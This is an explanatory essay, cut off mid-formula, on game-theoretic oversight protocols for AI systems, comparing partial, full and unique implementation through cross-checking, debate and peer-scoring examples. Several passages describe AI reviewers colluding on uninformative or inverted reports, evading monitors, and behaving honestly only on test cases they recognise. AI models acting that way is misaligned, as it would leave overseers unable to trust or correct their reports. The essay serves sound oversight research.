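# Unique versus partial implementation in AI oversight protocols

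## Oversight protocols as games, and what it means to implement an outcome

An AI oversight protocol is a set of rules under which AI systems check, score or argue with one another, so that someone can rely on a result without verifying it directly. The rules fix who moves when, what each system may say or do, and how it is rewarded. The *overseer* is the human, or the simpler system that a human trusts, who sets the rules and acts on the result. Many proposed protocols come with a proof that honest behaviour is an equilibrium, meaning that no system gains by being dishonest if the others are honest. Such a proof does not rule out other equilibria under the same rules, in which the systems mislead the overseer or tell it nothing. Economists call the guarantee that one good equilibrium exists *partial implementation*. Two stronger standards, *full* and *unique* implementation, also rule out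 the bad equilibria. How much the difference matters depends on what the other equilibria look like, how likely AI systems are to end up in one, and what removing them would require.

Overseers turn to AI checkers because human judgment is scarce and, on some tasks, no longer sufficient. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an AI agent that carries out a research project in quantitative social science. The finished paper rests on many small choices, any of which could be a disguised cheat, such as computing hundreds of subgroup statistics and then writing up the most surprising one. Even an expert would struggle to judge the paper by reading it. Volume is also a problem. Anthropic reported in *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* that its code output per engineer had grown 200% in a year, that human review had become a bottleneck, and that a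 team of AI agents now reviews nearly every code change. In a survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders, paid for by a vendor of AI code review, 47% said their organisations rely on AI agents to review code that those same agents wrote (Kerner, 2026, *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code*).

Researchers call the general problem *scalable oversight* and have designed protocols for it. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found no documented case of a frontier AI lab using one of these protocols in production. AI systems already check other AI systems' work, as in everyday code review, but that practice has developed without the theory, which concerns protocols that exist mostly on paper.

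Cross-checking is one of two kinds of protocol that come up repeatedly. The overseer puts the same question to several AI systems separately and compares their reports. Because the overseer cannot look up the answer, it rewards each system for agreeing with the others or, in a refinement called peer scoring, for how well its report predicts theirs.

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) describes a game in which two AI systems each answer a question and then take turns making short statements before a human judge picks the winner. The game is zero-sum (one debater's gain is the other's loss), so each has a reason to point out any flaw in the other's case that the judge can understand.

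### The terms of the game

The AI systems that take part in a protocol are its *players*. Each has *private information*, also called its *type*, which is whatever it knows and the overseer does not. In code review, this might be just what the system found in the code. The type is broader in *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control* (Bergemann, Koh and Morris, 2026), where it includes the system's preferences, the actions it can perform and what it can learn. In that paper's model, a system can hide an ability but cannot fake one it lacks, an assumption that suits AI systems well.

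A *strategy* is a complete plan that specifies a move for every piece of private information the player might have. "Report whatever I find" and "report that all is well, whatever I find" are both strategies. A player's *payoff* is the number it tries to maximize. For an AI system, the payoff may be the literal reward in training or shorthand for a consistent pattern in the system's choices. Bergemann and colleagues accept either reading.

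An *equilibrium* is a set of strategies, one per player, from which no player gains by deviating alone. Where players have private information, the relevant version is *Bayesian equilibrium*. A player in this setting does not know what the others have found, so it works out how likely each possibility is, given its own finding, and averages its payoff over them. Write t for a player's finding, s(t) for the message its strategy prescribes, and U(m | t) for its average payoff from sending message m after finding t, while the others keep to their strategies. The strategies form a Bayesian equilibrium if, for every player, every finding t and every alternative message m,

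U(s(t) | t) ≥ U(m | t).

The definition holds the other players' strategies fixed. Dominance is a stricter condition. A *dominant strategy* is a best choice whatever the others do, so a player who has one doesn't need to guess how they will behave. Li and colleagues designed a debate protocol in which honesty is dominant for both debaters, and they argue that this makes a more stable training target than the weaker equilibrium guarantee of an earlier protocol. Most cross-checking schemes don't make honesty dominant, and a small example shows why.

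### Two reviewers and one payment rule

Suppose an overseer wants to know which pieces of code contain a flaw, and half of them do. Two AI reviewers inspect each piece separately. Each reaches the correct conclusion with probability 0.9, and their errors are independent. Each then reports "flawed" or "fine". The overseer cannot check the code, so it gives each reviewer a reward of 1 if the two reports match and 0 if they differ.

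Honest reporting is an equilibrium. Suppose one reviewer has seen a flaw and the other reports honestly. Flawed and sound code are equally common, so the code is flawed with probability 0.9. The other reviewer has also seen a flaw if the code is flawed and it judged correctly (0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81), or if the code is sound and it made a mistake (0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01). Reporting "flawed" therefore earns the first reviewer 0.82 on average, against 0.18 for reporting "fine". The same arithmetic applies to a reviewer that has seen no flaw, so neither reviewer gains by lying when the other is honest.

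The overseer does well out of this equilibrium. When both reports say "flawed", the code is flawed with probability 0.81/0.82, or about 98.8%.

Suppose that both reviewers report "fine" about everything. Their reports always match, so each earns 1. A reviewer that sees a flaw and reports it earns 0, because the other reviewer still reports "fine". Neither reviewer gains by deviating alone, so this too is an equilibrium, and it earns each reviewer more than honest reporting does. The overseer learns nothing, because the chance of a flaw is one half both before and after the reports. The same is true if both reviewers always report "flawed".

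In another equilibrium, each reviewer reports the opposite of what it saw. Two inverted reports match exactly when two honest ones would have, so the probability of a match is again 0.82. If one reviewer switches to the truth while the other keeps inverting, that probability drops to 0.18.

| What both reviewers do | Average pay | Pay after a lone switch to the other word | Chance of a flaw when both report "flawed" |
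|---|---|---|---|
| Report what they saw | 0.82 | 0.18 | 98.8% |
| Report the opposite | 0.82 | 0.18 | 1.2% |
| Always report "fine" | 1 | 0 | (never happens) |
| Always report "flawed" | 1 | 0 | 50% |

These four are the only equilibria in which the reviewers do not randomise. There are more if they do, such as one where each reviewer ignores the code, tosses a coin and earns 0.5 on average.

The inverted equilibrium is harder to detect than the empty ones. An overseer that reads a thousand reports without seeing the word "flawed" will suspect a problem, but inverted reports show the same pattern as honest ones. In either case, both reports are "flawed" 41% of the time, both are "fine" 41% of the time, and they disagree in the remaining 18%. An overseer that knew about the inversion could recover all the information by flipping every report, but it can't discover the inversion from the reports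 alone.

Honesty is not a dominant strategy here, because the best report depends on what the other reviewer does. Whether honesty is an equilibrium also depends on the even odds that the code is flawed. If only one piece of code in ten were flawed, a reviewer that saw a flaw would put the chance of the other seeing it too at one half, and would have no reason to prefer an honest report. And because equilibrium considers only players who deviate alone, it does not rule out joint deviations, such as both reviewers switching from honesty to "always fine", which would raise each one's payoff from 0.82 to 1.

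Economists know this structure well. *Information About Other Agents in Mechanism Design* (Yan, 2025) opens with a firm that pays two analysts only when their reports of market demand agree. It is an equilibrium for both analysts to report truthfully, but also for both to always report "high", always report "low", or always report the opposite of what they saw.

### Partial, full and unique implementation

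To *implement* an outcome is to set rules whose equilibria produce it. Suppose the overseer wants an accurate record of what each reviewer saw. It cannot ask for a record of the truth about the code, because the reviewers are sometimes wrong. The three standards differ in how many of the protocol's equilibria must produce the record the overseer wants.

*Partial implementation* requires at least one equilibrium with the wanted outcome. Payment for matching reports meets this requirement because honest reporting is an equilibrium. *Full implementation* requires that an equilibrium exist and that every equilibrium give the wanted outcome. Payment for matching reports fails here because of the other equilibria in the table, any one of which would be enough. *Unique implementation* requires exactly one equilibrium, which must give the wanted outcome.

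Full implementation requires every equilibrium to produce the intended outcome, while unique implementation also requires that there be only one equilibrium. If the overseer could check the code afterwards and paid each reviewer 1 for a correct report, regardless of what the other one said, honesty would earn 0.9 on average and lying 0.1. Honesty would then be dominant and the honest equilibrium would be the only one, so implementation would be unique. Now suppose the reviewers could also write "defective" instead of "flawed", and the overseer treated the two words alike. A reviewer that had seen a flaw would have no reason to prefer either word, so the protocol would have many equilibria, one for each habit of wording, all producing the same record. Implementation would still be full but no longer unique, and an overseer that acts only on the record would be no worse off.

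A unique equilibrium can also be bad. If an overseer paid 1 for every report of "fine", the protocol would have a single equilibrium, in which every report is "fine" and the overseer learns nothing.

A dominant strategy also doesn't always guarantee uniqueness, because other strategies can tie with it. Suppose that checking code is expensive, so the overseer checks a reviewer's report, and pays for accuracy, only when the *other* reviewer has reported "flawed". Honesty is still dominant in the sense defined above, because no other strategy earns more. But if both reviewers always report "fine", no checks take place and neither can earn anything by changing its own report, so this is a second equilibrium alongside honesty. It would not exist if honesty were strictly dominant, meaning that it earned more than every alternative whatever the other reviewer did.

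Terminology varies between authors, which can mislead readers. Yan uses "partial" and "full" as here. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Mechanism Design Theory* (2007), written to explain that year's economics prize, calls implementation "weak" if every equilibrium is optimal, and "full" if, in addition, every optimal outcome arises in some equilibrium. Weak and full implementation in this sense coincide when the overseer has exactly one acceptable outcome for each set of findings, as in the reviewer example.

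"AI safety via debate", the original debate proposal, rests on the claim that in a debate it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. Irving and colleagues hoped, but did not prove, that if this claim holds, the protocol meets the stronger standard: both debaters try to tell the truth in *all* Nash equilibria of the game, meaning equilibria in the basic sense given above.

### What the revelation principle settles

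Much of mechanism design, the economic theory of designing rules, rests on the revelation principle. A protocol could have players bid, vote, bargain over several rounds or send messages in an invented code, among many other possibilities. The principle lets a designer consider only *direct* protocols, in which each player states its private information.

1. Take any protocol at all, and pick one of its equilibria. In that equilibrium a player with finding t sends some message, m(t).
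2. Build a new protocol that asks each player for its finding. When a player reports t, the new protocol sends m(t) on its behalf and applies the old rules to the result.
3. Suppose that a player with finding t could gain in the new protocol by claiming a different finding, t′. The false claim would lead the protocol to send m(t′).
4. The player could then have gained in the old protocol too, by sending m(t′) itself. But the old strategies were an equilibrium, so no such gain exists.

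Truthful reporting is therefore an equilibrium of the new protocol, and it leads to the same outcome as the old equilibrium. If no direct protocol has a truthful equilibrium with the outcome the overseer wants, then no protocol of any kind has an equilibrium with that outcome. So for partial implementation, the designer only needs to check whether reporting truthfully is a best reply when the others report truthfully.

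The four steps do not address the equilibria that the designer did not pick, and they work even if the chosen equilibrium is a bad one. If the designer picks the equilibrium in which both reviewers invert their findings, the construction yields a protocol in which each reviewer reports what it saw and the protocol flips the report before filing it. Truthful reporting is an equilibrium of this new protocol, but the overseer's record is as wrong as before. If the designer picks the honest equilibrium, the construction returns the original protocol, which still has all its other equilibria, including "always fine".

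Institutions that people use can also have multiple equilibria. In a double auction, a buyer and a seller each name a price, and they trade if the bid exceeds the asking price. Leininger, Linhart and Radner found in 1989 that this game has infinitely many equilibria. According to the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences, these range from the most efficient trade that private information permits to no gains from trade.

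If a designer uses the revelation principle to narrow the search before dealing with the extra equilibria, the narrowing can eliminate the protocols that have no bad equilibria. Whitmeyer (2026), in *Principal Revelations of the Revelation Principle*, considers a designer who scores each protocol by applying a fixed rule to the set of payoffs the designer could get in its equilibria. The score might be the worst payoff, the best, or an average of the two. Whitmeyer proves that restricting attention to truthful direct protocols is harmless in every environment only if the score is the best payoff. He calls the revelation principle a "principle of optimism" because a designer who relies on it in every environment is assuming that the players will settle on the designer's favourite equilibrium.

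Whitmeyer's proof uses a game much like the reviewers'. Two agents each hold one private bit and report 0 or 1. Each gets a payoff of 0 if both tell the truth or both lie, and −1 if only one lies. The designer prefers that both tell the truth, but both lying is also an equilibrium. Whitmeyer then gives each agent a third message, C, and chooses the agents' payoffs so that sending C is always better than lying. Once lying is ruled out, telling the truth is better than sending C. The only remaining equilibrium is the truthful one, in which neither agent ever sends C. No direct protocol can do this, because it has exactly as many messages as there are findings, and getting the designer's best payoff uses all of them, which leaves no spare message that an agent would prefer to lying.

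The example is hand-built, with preferences chosen to make C work, so it shows that the loss can happen but gives little evidence of how often it does. Still, it should worry anyone who designs oversight by asking AI systems for their findings and proving that honest answers form an equilibrium. Designers who use this method consider only protocols that ask for findings directly, and the protocol without a bad equilibrium may take a different form.

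### The stronger standard

In a 1977 working paper, the economist Eric Maskin gave the first general account of when a designer can make every equilibrium good. His work grew into the field of *implementation theory*. Maskin showed that a protocol can fully implement an overseer's goal in Nash equilibrium only if the goal meets a condition now known as Maskin monotonicity.

Maskin (2007), in *Mechanism Design*, his Nobel lecture, gives an example in which the designer gets a unique good equilibrium without ever checking the facts. An energy authority must choose one fuel for two consumers, Alice and Bob. They know which of two states of the world holds, and the authority does not. Their rankings, best first, are these:

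| | Alice | Bob | What the authority wants |
|---|---|---|---|
| State 1 | gas, oil, coal, nuclear | nuclear, oil, coal, gas | oil |
| State 2 | nuclear, gas, coal, oil | oil, gas, coal, nuclear | gas |

The authority learns nothing by asking Alice and Bob directly which state they are in. If it chooses oil when both say "state 1", gas when both say "state 2", and tosses a coin when they disagree, Alice will always say "state 2" because she prefers gas in both states. Bob will always say "state 1" because he prefers oil in both, so the authority tosses a coin every time.

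In Maskin's alternative, Alice chooses Top or Bottom while Bob chooses Left or Right. Top and Left give oil, Top and Right give coal, Bottom and Left give nuclear power, and Bottom and Right give gas. In state 1, Left is better for Bob whatever Alice does, and Alice's best reply to Left is Top, so they get oil. In state 2, Bottom is better for Alice whatever Bob does, and Bob's best reply to Bottom is Right, so they get gas. Each state has only one equilibrium, and it gives the fuel the authority wants.

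To write this table, the authority has to know how Alice and Bob would rank the fuels in each state, even though it does not know the state itself. Alice and Bob must both know the state for certain. An overseer of AI systems usually doesn't know how the players would rank the outcomes in each state, and its reviewers, who are wrong one time in ten, can't be certain of the state. Later economists extended Maskin's results to players with private information like the reviewers'.

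Work on AI systems has so far drawn more on the revelation principle than on implementation theory. Bergemann and colleagues prove one version of the principle for a single AI agent whose aims and abilities are unknown, and another for several agents that hold beliefs about one another. They say they mostly aim for partial implementation. They leave full implementation to future work, and expect it could help deter collusion among agents.

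## The argument that one good equilibrium is not enough

The case for demanding more than partial implementation has four premises and a conclusion.

1. The usual proof about an oversight protocol establishes only that honest play is an equilibrium.
2. The same rules can also have a bad equilibrium.
3. AI systems may reach the bad equilibrium because they share training, communicate, earn more there or have a common aim.
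4. An overseer who cannot check the answers may be unable to tell from the record which equilibrium the systems are playing.
5. The guarantee should therefore cover every equilibrium of the protocol.

Any of the premises can fail for a particular protocol, and it takes a different kind of evidence to find out in each case.

### Where the argument can fail

Some proofs already establish more than the existence of an honest equilibrium. Li and colleagues made honesty a dominant strategy in their debate protocol. Bergemann and colleagues prove both partial and unique implementation results in one paper. In their peer-scoring example, rewards are free and unlimited, and the AI agents hold distinct beliefs about one another. The designer can then implement any outcome in the partial sense. In another example, a weak monitor chooses the reward schedule for a stronger system. Bergemann and colleagues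 construct a menu from which the monitor has a single best choice, and that choice makes the action the human wants the stronger system's single best action. A reader can tell which kind of proof a protocol has, without running an experiment, by checking whether the theorem covers one equilibrium or all of them.

The second premise needs an example for each protocol, because extra equilibria can be harmless, like the reviewers' choice between "flawed" and "defective". Chen, Mueller-Frank and Pai (2022), in *Continuous implementation with direct revelation mechanisms*, give an example of a harmful one. A government sells an oil licence to one of two bidders in a second-price auction, where the higher bidder wins and pays the other's bid. Each bidder has seen the same number of independent estimates of whether the tract holds oil. In one equilibrium, each bids what the tract would be worth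 if its rival's estimates were as favourable as its own. In another, one bidder always makes the lowest possible bid and the other always makes the highest, regardless of their estimates. The government then sells at the lowest price and learns nothing from the bids about whether the tract holds oil. To settle the premise for an oversight protocol, someone has to find an equilibrium like this or prove that none exists.

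The third premise is the most contestable, because a bad equilibrium does the overseer no harm if nobody plays it. Suppose that AI systems come out of training with a habit of reporting what they see. Each then has reason to expect the others to be honest, which makes honesty its best reply. Shared training could strengthen this effect, since two copies of a model are likely to settle on the same equilibrium, good or bad.

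There are also reasons to think that bad equilibria could arise. In the earlier example, the two reviewers earn more by always reporting "fine" than by being honest. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) points out that a protocol in which a model monitors another instance of itself needs measures against collusion. *Institutional AI* (2026) warns that undesirable equilibria can emerge among agents that each look acceptable in isolation, so vetting each agent separately may miss them. This evidence gives little indication of how often bad equilibria arise. To measure that, researchers would have to train many groups of systems under the same protocol, from different starting points, on tasks whose answers the researchers already know. A later section covers the experiments so far.

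The fourth premise assumes that an overseer can't detect a bad equilibrium without checking the answers. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (2026) proposes separate overseer agents that look for suspiciously stable patterns in the other agents' outputs, and for hidden signals in their messages, tool calls and memory. This screening would probably catch reviewers who report "fine" about everything, but it could miss reviewers who invert their findings, because their record has the same pattern as an honest reviewer's.

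A handful of test cases would expose the inversion. Suppose the overseer slips in five pieces of code whose condition it already knows. A reviewer whose findings are right 90% of the time will get most of the five wrong less than 1% of the time if it reports honestly, and more than 99% of the time if it inverts its findings.

But the test works only if the reviewers can't recognise the test cases. If both reviewers can tell which code the overseer can check, payment for matching reports has another equilibrium, in which they report honestly on that code, and so pass every test, but report "fine" on everything else. We therefore need evidence on whether the systems can distinguish tasks the overseer can check from tasks it can't. If they can't, a weaker guarantee is probably enough for an overseer with a few known answers.

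Even if all four premises hold, ruling out a bad equilibrium is worthwhile only if its expected harm outweighs the drawbacks of the stronger guarantee. That expected harm depends on how likely the bad equilibrium is, which nobody knows well. A second argument for full implementation does not rely on this probability.

### Small errors in the designer's model

A designer works from a model of what the players know and what they believe about one another, and that model is bound to be slightly wrong. Oury and Tercieux (2012), in *Continuous Implementation*, asked when partial implementation survives small errors in the model. They found that this robustness is closely connected to full implementation, even though nobody in their setting colludes.

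In their theorem, a player's type includes its beliefs about the facts, its beliefs about the other players' beliefs, and so on through all higher orders. The designer's model contains finitely many types. A *nearby* type has almost the same beliefs as one of these types up to some high order, but may have quite different beliefs beyond that order. The designer's goal assigns an outcome to each combination of types in the model.

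A protocol *continuously implements* the goal if every larger model that contains the designer's model has an equilibrium in which the types in the designer's model do not randomise, and outcomes approach the ones the goal assigns as types approach those in the designer's model. The larger models may contain infinitely many types, as long as the types are countable.

The theorem also uses the idea of a *rationalizable* message. To find these messages, we first delete every message that is not a best reply to any belief about what the others will do. We then repeat this, each time considering only beliefs in which the others send messages that remain. The messages that survive every round are rationalizable. Every message that a player sends in an equilibrium is rationalizable, so if all rationalizable messages lead to the right outcome, all equilibria do too.

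Oury and Tercieux prove the theorem in a supplement to their article. If a protocol has finitely many messages and every rationalizable combination of messages gives the outcome the goal assigns, the protocol continuously implements the goal. Conversely, if a protocol with a finite or infinite list of messages continuously implements the goal, then there is a version of it, with the same rules but possibly fewer messages, in which every rationalizable combination gives the right outcome. The converse assumes that types in the designer's model regard messages as costless, but that nearby types may put a small probability on a cost or benefit that tips them towards a particular message.

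The two code reviewers illustrate the logic. The overseer pays them for matching reports, and ordinary reviewers are honest. Now add some unusual reviewers, each of which has seen a flaw:

- Reviewer 1 believes, as an ordinary reviewer would, that the code is flawed with probability 0.9. But it is convinced that its colleague saw nothing wrong. It expects the colleague to report "fine", so it reports "fine" too.
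- Reviewer 2 has ordinary beliefs about the code and about what its colleague thinks of the code. It differs from an ordinary reviewer only in believing that a colleague who saw a flaw would be like Reviewer 1. It therefore expects to hear "fine" whatever the colleague saw, and reports "fine".
- Reviewer 3 believes that a colleague who saw a flaw would be like Reviewer 2, and so on.

Reviewer 100's beliefs match the designer's model up to the hundredth order, yet it still reports "fine" after seeing a flaw. Reports do not converge to the honest one further along the chain, so the payment rule does not continuously implement an honest record. This happens even though none of the reviewers wants to mislead anyone or has colluded with another.

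A reviewer that has seen a flaw can still rationalizably report "fine", because that is the best reply to a colleague who always reports "fine". The chain can therefore continue indefinitely. In a finite protocol where each finding had only one rationalizable report, it would end after a limited number of steps. In the general proof, the small message costs break ties, so a message that was one of several best replies becomes the only best reply.

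A protocol can continuously implement its goal and still have a bad equilibrium that uses messages unnecessary for the good one. The theorem implies that such a protocol has a trimmed version without the bad equilibrium. Chen and colleagues have a sharper result, which doesn't require message costs, for direct protocols, in which players report their types. Truthful reporting survives small errors of this kind exactly when the truth is each type's only rationalizable report, counting reports that always have the same consequences as one.

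There are some goals that no protocol can achieve. De Clippel, Saran and Serrano (2021), in *Continuous Level-k Mechanism Design*, describe a buyer who values a good at $50 if its quality is low and $60 if it is high, and a seller who places no value on keeping it. Both know the quality. The designer wants a sale at $25 if the quality is low and at $30 if it is high. A simple protocol asks both for the quality and cancels the sale if they disagree. Honesty is then an equilibrium, because each strictly loses by lying alone. But no protocol can both preserve that strict incentive and keep the outcome close to the goal under every small error in the model.

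The obstacle is related to Maskin's monotonicity condition for full implementation. The condition requires that an outcome chosen in one state also be chosen in another, unless some player prefers an alternative to it in the second state but not in the first. When quality rises from low to high, the seller's preferences stay the same and the buyer only becomes keener to buy at $25. Monotonicity therefore requires the price to stay at $25, but the designer wants $30. The working-paper version of *Continuous Implementation* proves that every continuously implementable goal must satisfy monotonicity when the players know the state for certain.

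How much this matters depends on what counts as a small error. Oury and Tercieux's definition allows a nearby type's beliefs to differ greatly at very high orders. Chen and colleagues also consider a stricter definition, under which nearby types must have similar beliefs at every order at once. Under that definition, partial implementation still holds as long as honesty is strictly better than lying in the designer's model, apart from lies that make no difference. The reviewer example easily meets this condition. Suppose it is common knowledge that each reviewer is ordinary with probability 0.99, whatever its colleague has seen. A reviewer that reports honestly still earns at least 0.81 on average, while one that lies earns at most 0.19.

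The oil auction shows that the difference between the two definitions can arise in an ordinary setting. Suppose the law limits each bidder to a fixed number of estimates. The intended equilibrium survives if each bidder suspects that its rival may have taken fewer, but not if each suspects that its rival may have broken the law and taken more, with no upper limit on how many.

The argument also assumes that players can reason through arbitrarily many orders of belief. De Clippel and colleagues replace equilibrium with *level-k* reasoning, in which a level-1 player best-responds to honest reports, a level-2 player best-responds to a level-1 player, and so on up to some limit. Experiments with people usually put the limit at three or four. In the model with truthful starting points, two weak conditions are enough for robustness to small errors: the goal varies continuously with the players'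 information, and truth-telling is strictly better wherever a lie would change the outcome.

It is an open question whether AI systems reason like this. Bergemann and colleagues note that current systems may lack sophisticated beliefs about other agents' beliefs, but that future systems may be better than humans at strategic thinking. If they are, Oury and Tercieux's argument could become more relevant as the systems improve.

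Another solution is to pay the players. *Continuous implementation with payoff knowledge* keeps an assumption about what is known of payoffs, which Oury and Tercieux drop. If the players' information is also suitably correlated, as it is in nearly all cases, arbitrarily small payments make any incentive-compatible goal continuously implementable. An overseer that can freely adjust AI rewards might be well placed to use such payments if its assumptions about payoffs are right, but they may be wrong for AI systems with unknown aims.

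### Designing for the worst equilibrium

A cautious designer can judge each protocol by its worst equilibrium, without predicting which one the players will reach. By this standard, paying for matching reports is useless to the overseer. Two reports of "flawed" mean that the code is flawed with probability 98.8% in the honest equilibrium but 1.2% in the inverted one, so an overseer that prepared for the worst would ignore the reports.

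*Implementation via Information Design in Binary-Action Supermodular Games* (Morris, Oyama and Takahashi, 2024) develops the cautious approach for a designer who controls only what the players learn. Each player takes a high or a low action, and the high action becomes more attractive as more of the others take it. The designer wants high actions but expects the players to reach the equilibrium with the fewest of them, which always exists in such games. Morris and colleagues point out that a designer who picks the equilibrium assumes away the risk that the players fail to coordinate.

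Partial implementation requires *obedience*, meaning that each player is willing to follow the designer's recommendation if the others follow theirs. The cautious designer needs a stronger condition, *sequential obedience*. The designer puts the players in some order, possibly at random, and recommends the high action to them one by one. Each player must strictly prefer to follow the recommendation even if it expects only the players ahead of it to take the high action.

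Suppose two AI reviewers each choose between inspecting code thoroughly and skimming it. A reviewer that inspects earns 2 more than it would by skimming if the other also inspects, and 1 less if the other skims. Both inspecting is an equilibrium, and so is both skimming. If a fair coin decides the order and neither reviewer knows its place, inspecting gains each of them

½ × (−1) + ½ × 2 = 0.5

on average, so sequential obedience holds. If inspecting alone cost 3 instead of 1, the average would be −0.5 and the condition would fail. A biased coin would not help, because it makes one reviewer likelier to go second only by making the other likelier to go first. Yet both versions of the game satisfy obedience, so a designer who checked only for a good equilibrium would see no difference between them.

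Morris and colleagues prove that an outcome can be achieved even in the worst equilibrium essentially when it satisfies sequential obedience and the conditions for partial implementation. They assume that in at least one state of the world, the high action is best for every player whatever the others do. Players who might be in that state take the high action, which gives others a reason to take it, and so on. The reasoning is similar to that in the reviewer example, but here it works in the designer's favour. The theorem does not apply directly to cross-checking or debate, where players often have more than two options and may not want to match one another.

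Guarding against the worst equilibrium does not always require accepting a worse outcome. *Information Design and Full Implementation in Nonatomic Games* (2025) describes full implementation as protection against an adversary who selects the equilibrium. In some games with many small players, including certain models of traffic congestion, a designer can obtain that protection with simple recommendations. *Informational Puts* (Koh, Sanguanmoo and Uzui, 2024) studies coordination games that unfold over time. The designer stays silent while the players take the preferred action and releases carefully chosen information if they begin to lose confidence in it. The best outcome achievable under partial implementation then becomes the only equilibrium outcome.

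A designer who judges protocols only by their worst equilibrium can reject an excellent protocol in favour of a mediocre one, even if the excellent protocol's bad equilibrium almost never occurs. This caution makes sense when one failure would be catastrophic or when nobody can estimate how likely the bad equilibrium is, but it makes less sense for routine code review, where the overseer can observe some of the failures and change the rules.

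### The standard in current research

Recent work on debate requires good behaviour in every equilibrium, while the economists who have built general frameworks for AI agents mainly use partial implementation.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) counts a debate protocol as successful if every equilibrium leads the answering AI to give correct answers to almost all questions. This standard follows from the purpose of debate, which is to provide a training signal on questions too hard for humans to judge directly. The developer sets the rules and rewards, but training determines the strategies, so the developer cannot tell the debaters which equilibrium to play.

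The equilibria in these results are *Stackelberg equilibria*, in which one player commits to a strategy and the other then responds. Here the prover, which breaks an answer down into smaller claims, commits first, and the estimator responds by assigning probabilities to those claims. Brown-Cohen and colleagues chose this order because their proof builds an honest estimator by repeatedly playing the prover against itself, which is possible only once the prover's strategy is fixed.

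*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) sets out what a developer would have to show to argue that a research agent trained by debate is safe. One claim is that the agent makes mistakes in at most a small fraction of cases in *any* approximate global equilibrium of the debate game. In such an equilibrium, neither debater could gain more than a small amount by changing its policy, even to a completely different one. The claim covers approximate equilibria because training can't be expected to reach an exact one.

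Including approximate equilibria makes the standard more demanding, since a protocol with one exact equilibrium may have many approximate ones. Suppose an overseer checks one randomly chosen report in a thousand and gives a reward of 1 if that report is correct and 0 otherwise. A reviewer that is right 90% of the time earns an average of 0.0009 per report by being honest and 0.0001 by lying, so honesty is the only exact equilibrium. But if training stops improving a strategy once the possible gain falls below 0.001, the reviewer could end up reporting anything.

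If a guarantee covers every equilibrium, the developer doesn't have to argue about which one training will find, but still has to show that training finds one. Buhl and colleagues treat this as a separate claim and acknowledge a major gap in its support. Training might stop at a point where no small change helps, though a larger one might. The systems might also avoid trying strategies that would earn high rewards, so that training never reinforces them. Buhl and colleagues say nobody yet knows how to rule this out reliably.

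Bergemann and colleagues leave full implementation to future work and first ask how the evidence an AI agent can provide about its abilities interacts with the rewards and permissions that follow. The revelation principle makes that question tractable. They present their peer-scoring result as a benchmark and suggest that it might motivate more robust mechanisms that depend less on the fine details of agents' beliefs about one another, which the chain of unusual reviewers relies on.

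Tian (2026), in *Dynamic Mechanism and Information Design in AI-Agent Environments*, extends this framework to agents that act over time and whose actions can affect their later permissions. Tian proves a dynamic version of the revelation principle that covers obedience to the designer's recommendations as well as honest reports. Like the original, it concerns partial implementation. This suits Tian's aim of finding the best outcome a designer can achieve when agents hide both information and actions, because under partial implementation the incentive constraints define the set of achievable outcomes.

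The partial standard is also less risky in the single-agent parts of both frameworks. A single agent has no other player's behaviour to anticipate, so a protocol can have a second equilibrium only if the agent is indifferent between two courses of action. The designer can often break the tie with a small change in rewards. With two or more agents, there can be a bad equilibrium that each agent would do strictly worse by leaving alone, as with "always fine" for the reviewers, and a small change in rewards will not remove it.

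## Cross-checking several models when nobody can verify the answer

When flaws are rare, paying reviewers for matching reports gives them no reason to report one, even if each expects the other to be honest. Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser (2005), in *Eliciting Informative Feedback*, solved this problem for settings such as product reviews and academic refereeing, where no independent record of quality exists. Their peer-prediction method, the original form of peer scoring, works in four steps.

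1. The overseer works out, for each possible finding, what someone with that finding would expect another rater to have found.
2. Each rater reports a finding, and the overseer pairs it with another rater.
3. The overseer turns the first rater's report into a forecast of the second rater's report, using the probabilities from step 1.
4. The first rater's reward depends on how good that forecast turns out to be.

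The reward in step 4 comes from a *proper scoring rule*, a formula that gives a forecaster its highest expected score when the forecast matches its real beliefs. One such rule is the logarithm of the probability the forecast gave to the actual outcome. Its scores are negative, and closer to zero is better.

Miller and colleagues illustrate the method with a product that is equally likely to be of high or low quality. A rater has a good experience with a high-quality product 85% of the time and with a low-quality one 45% of the time. After a bad experience, a rater still thinks the next rater will have a good one with probability 0.54, so a rater rewarded for matching the next report would lie and report "good". Under the logarithmic rule, an honest report of "bad" is scored as a forecast of 0.54 that the next rater will report "good", and it earns −0.69 on average. A report of "good" is scored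 as a forecast of 0.71, which is too high given what the rater knows, and earns −0.75. The same method gives a code reviewer a reason to report a flaw even if only one piece of code in ten has one, because honesty scores −0.69 on average and lying scores −1.16.

This works whenever different findings lead a rater to different expectations about the other rater, which they do except by coincidence. Honesty is then a strict equilibrium, meaning that a rater who deviates alone does worse.

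But the proof assumes that the other rater is honest. If everyone else always reports "good", a rater that does the same scores −0.34, while one that reports "bad" scores −0.62, so always reporting "good" is an equilibrium too. It also scores better than honesty, which averages −0.63. Always reporting "bad" is another equilibrium, though it scores only −0.77. Dasgupta and Ghosh (2013) point out in *Crowdsourced Judgement Elicitation with Endogenous Proficiency* that in earlier peer-prediction schemes, both constant reports are equilibria and at least one of them scores better than honesty.

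### Peer scoring for AI agents

Bergemann and colleagues use peer scoring to control what AI agents do as well as what they report. In their two-agent example, the state of the world is 0 or 1 with equal probability. If it is 1, both agents have type H. If it is 0, one agent, equally likely to be either, has type L and the other has type H. Each agent sees only its own type.

| | Agent 2 is H | Agent 2 is L |
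|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 is H | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| Agent 1 is L | 1/4 | 0 |

The human gets a payoff of 1 if both agents choose the action that matches the state, and 0 otherwise, so the human wants action 1 only when both types are H. The human has to learn the types from the agents, who both prefer action 1 whatever the state when left to themselves.

An agent of type H believes that the other is H with probability 2/3 and L with probability 1/3. An agent of type L is certain that the other is H. Write these beliefs as (2/3, 1/3) and (1, 0). The score uses the quadratic rule. If an agent reports r and the other reports r′, the score is twice the probability that type r would have given to r′, minus the sum of the squares of type r's two probabilities:

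q(r, r′) = 2b(r′ | r) − [b(H | r)² + b(L | r)²].

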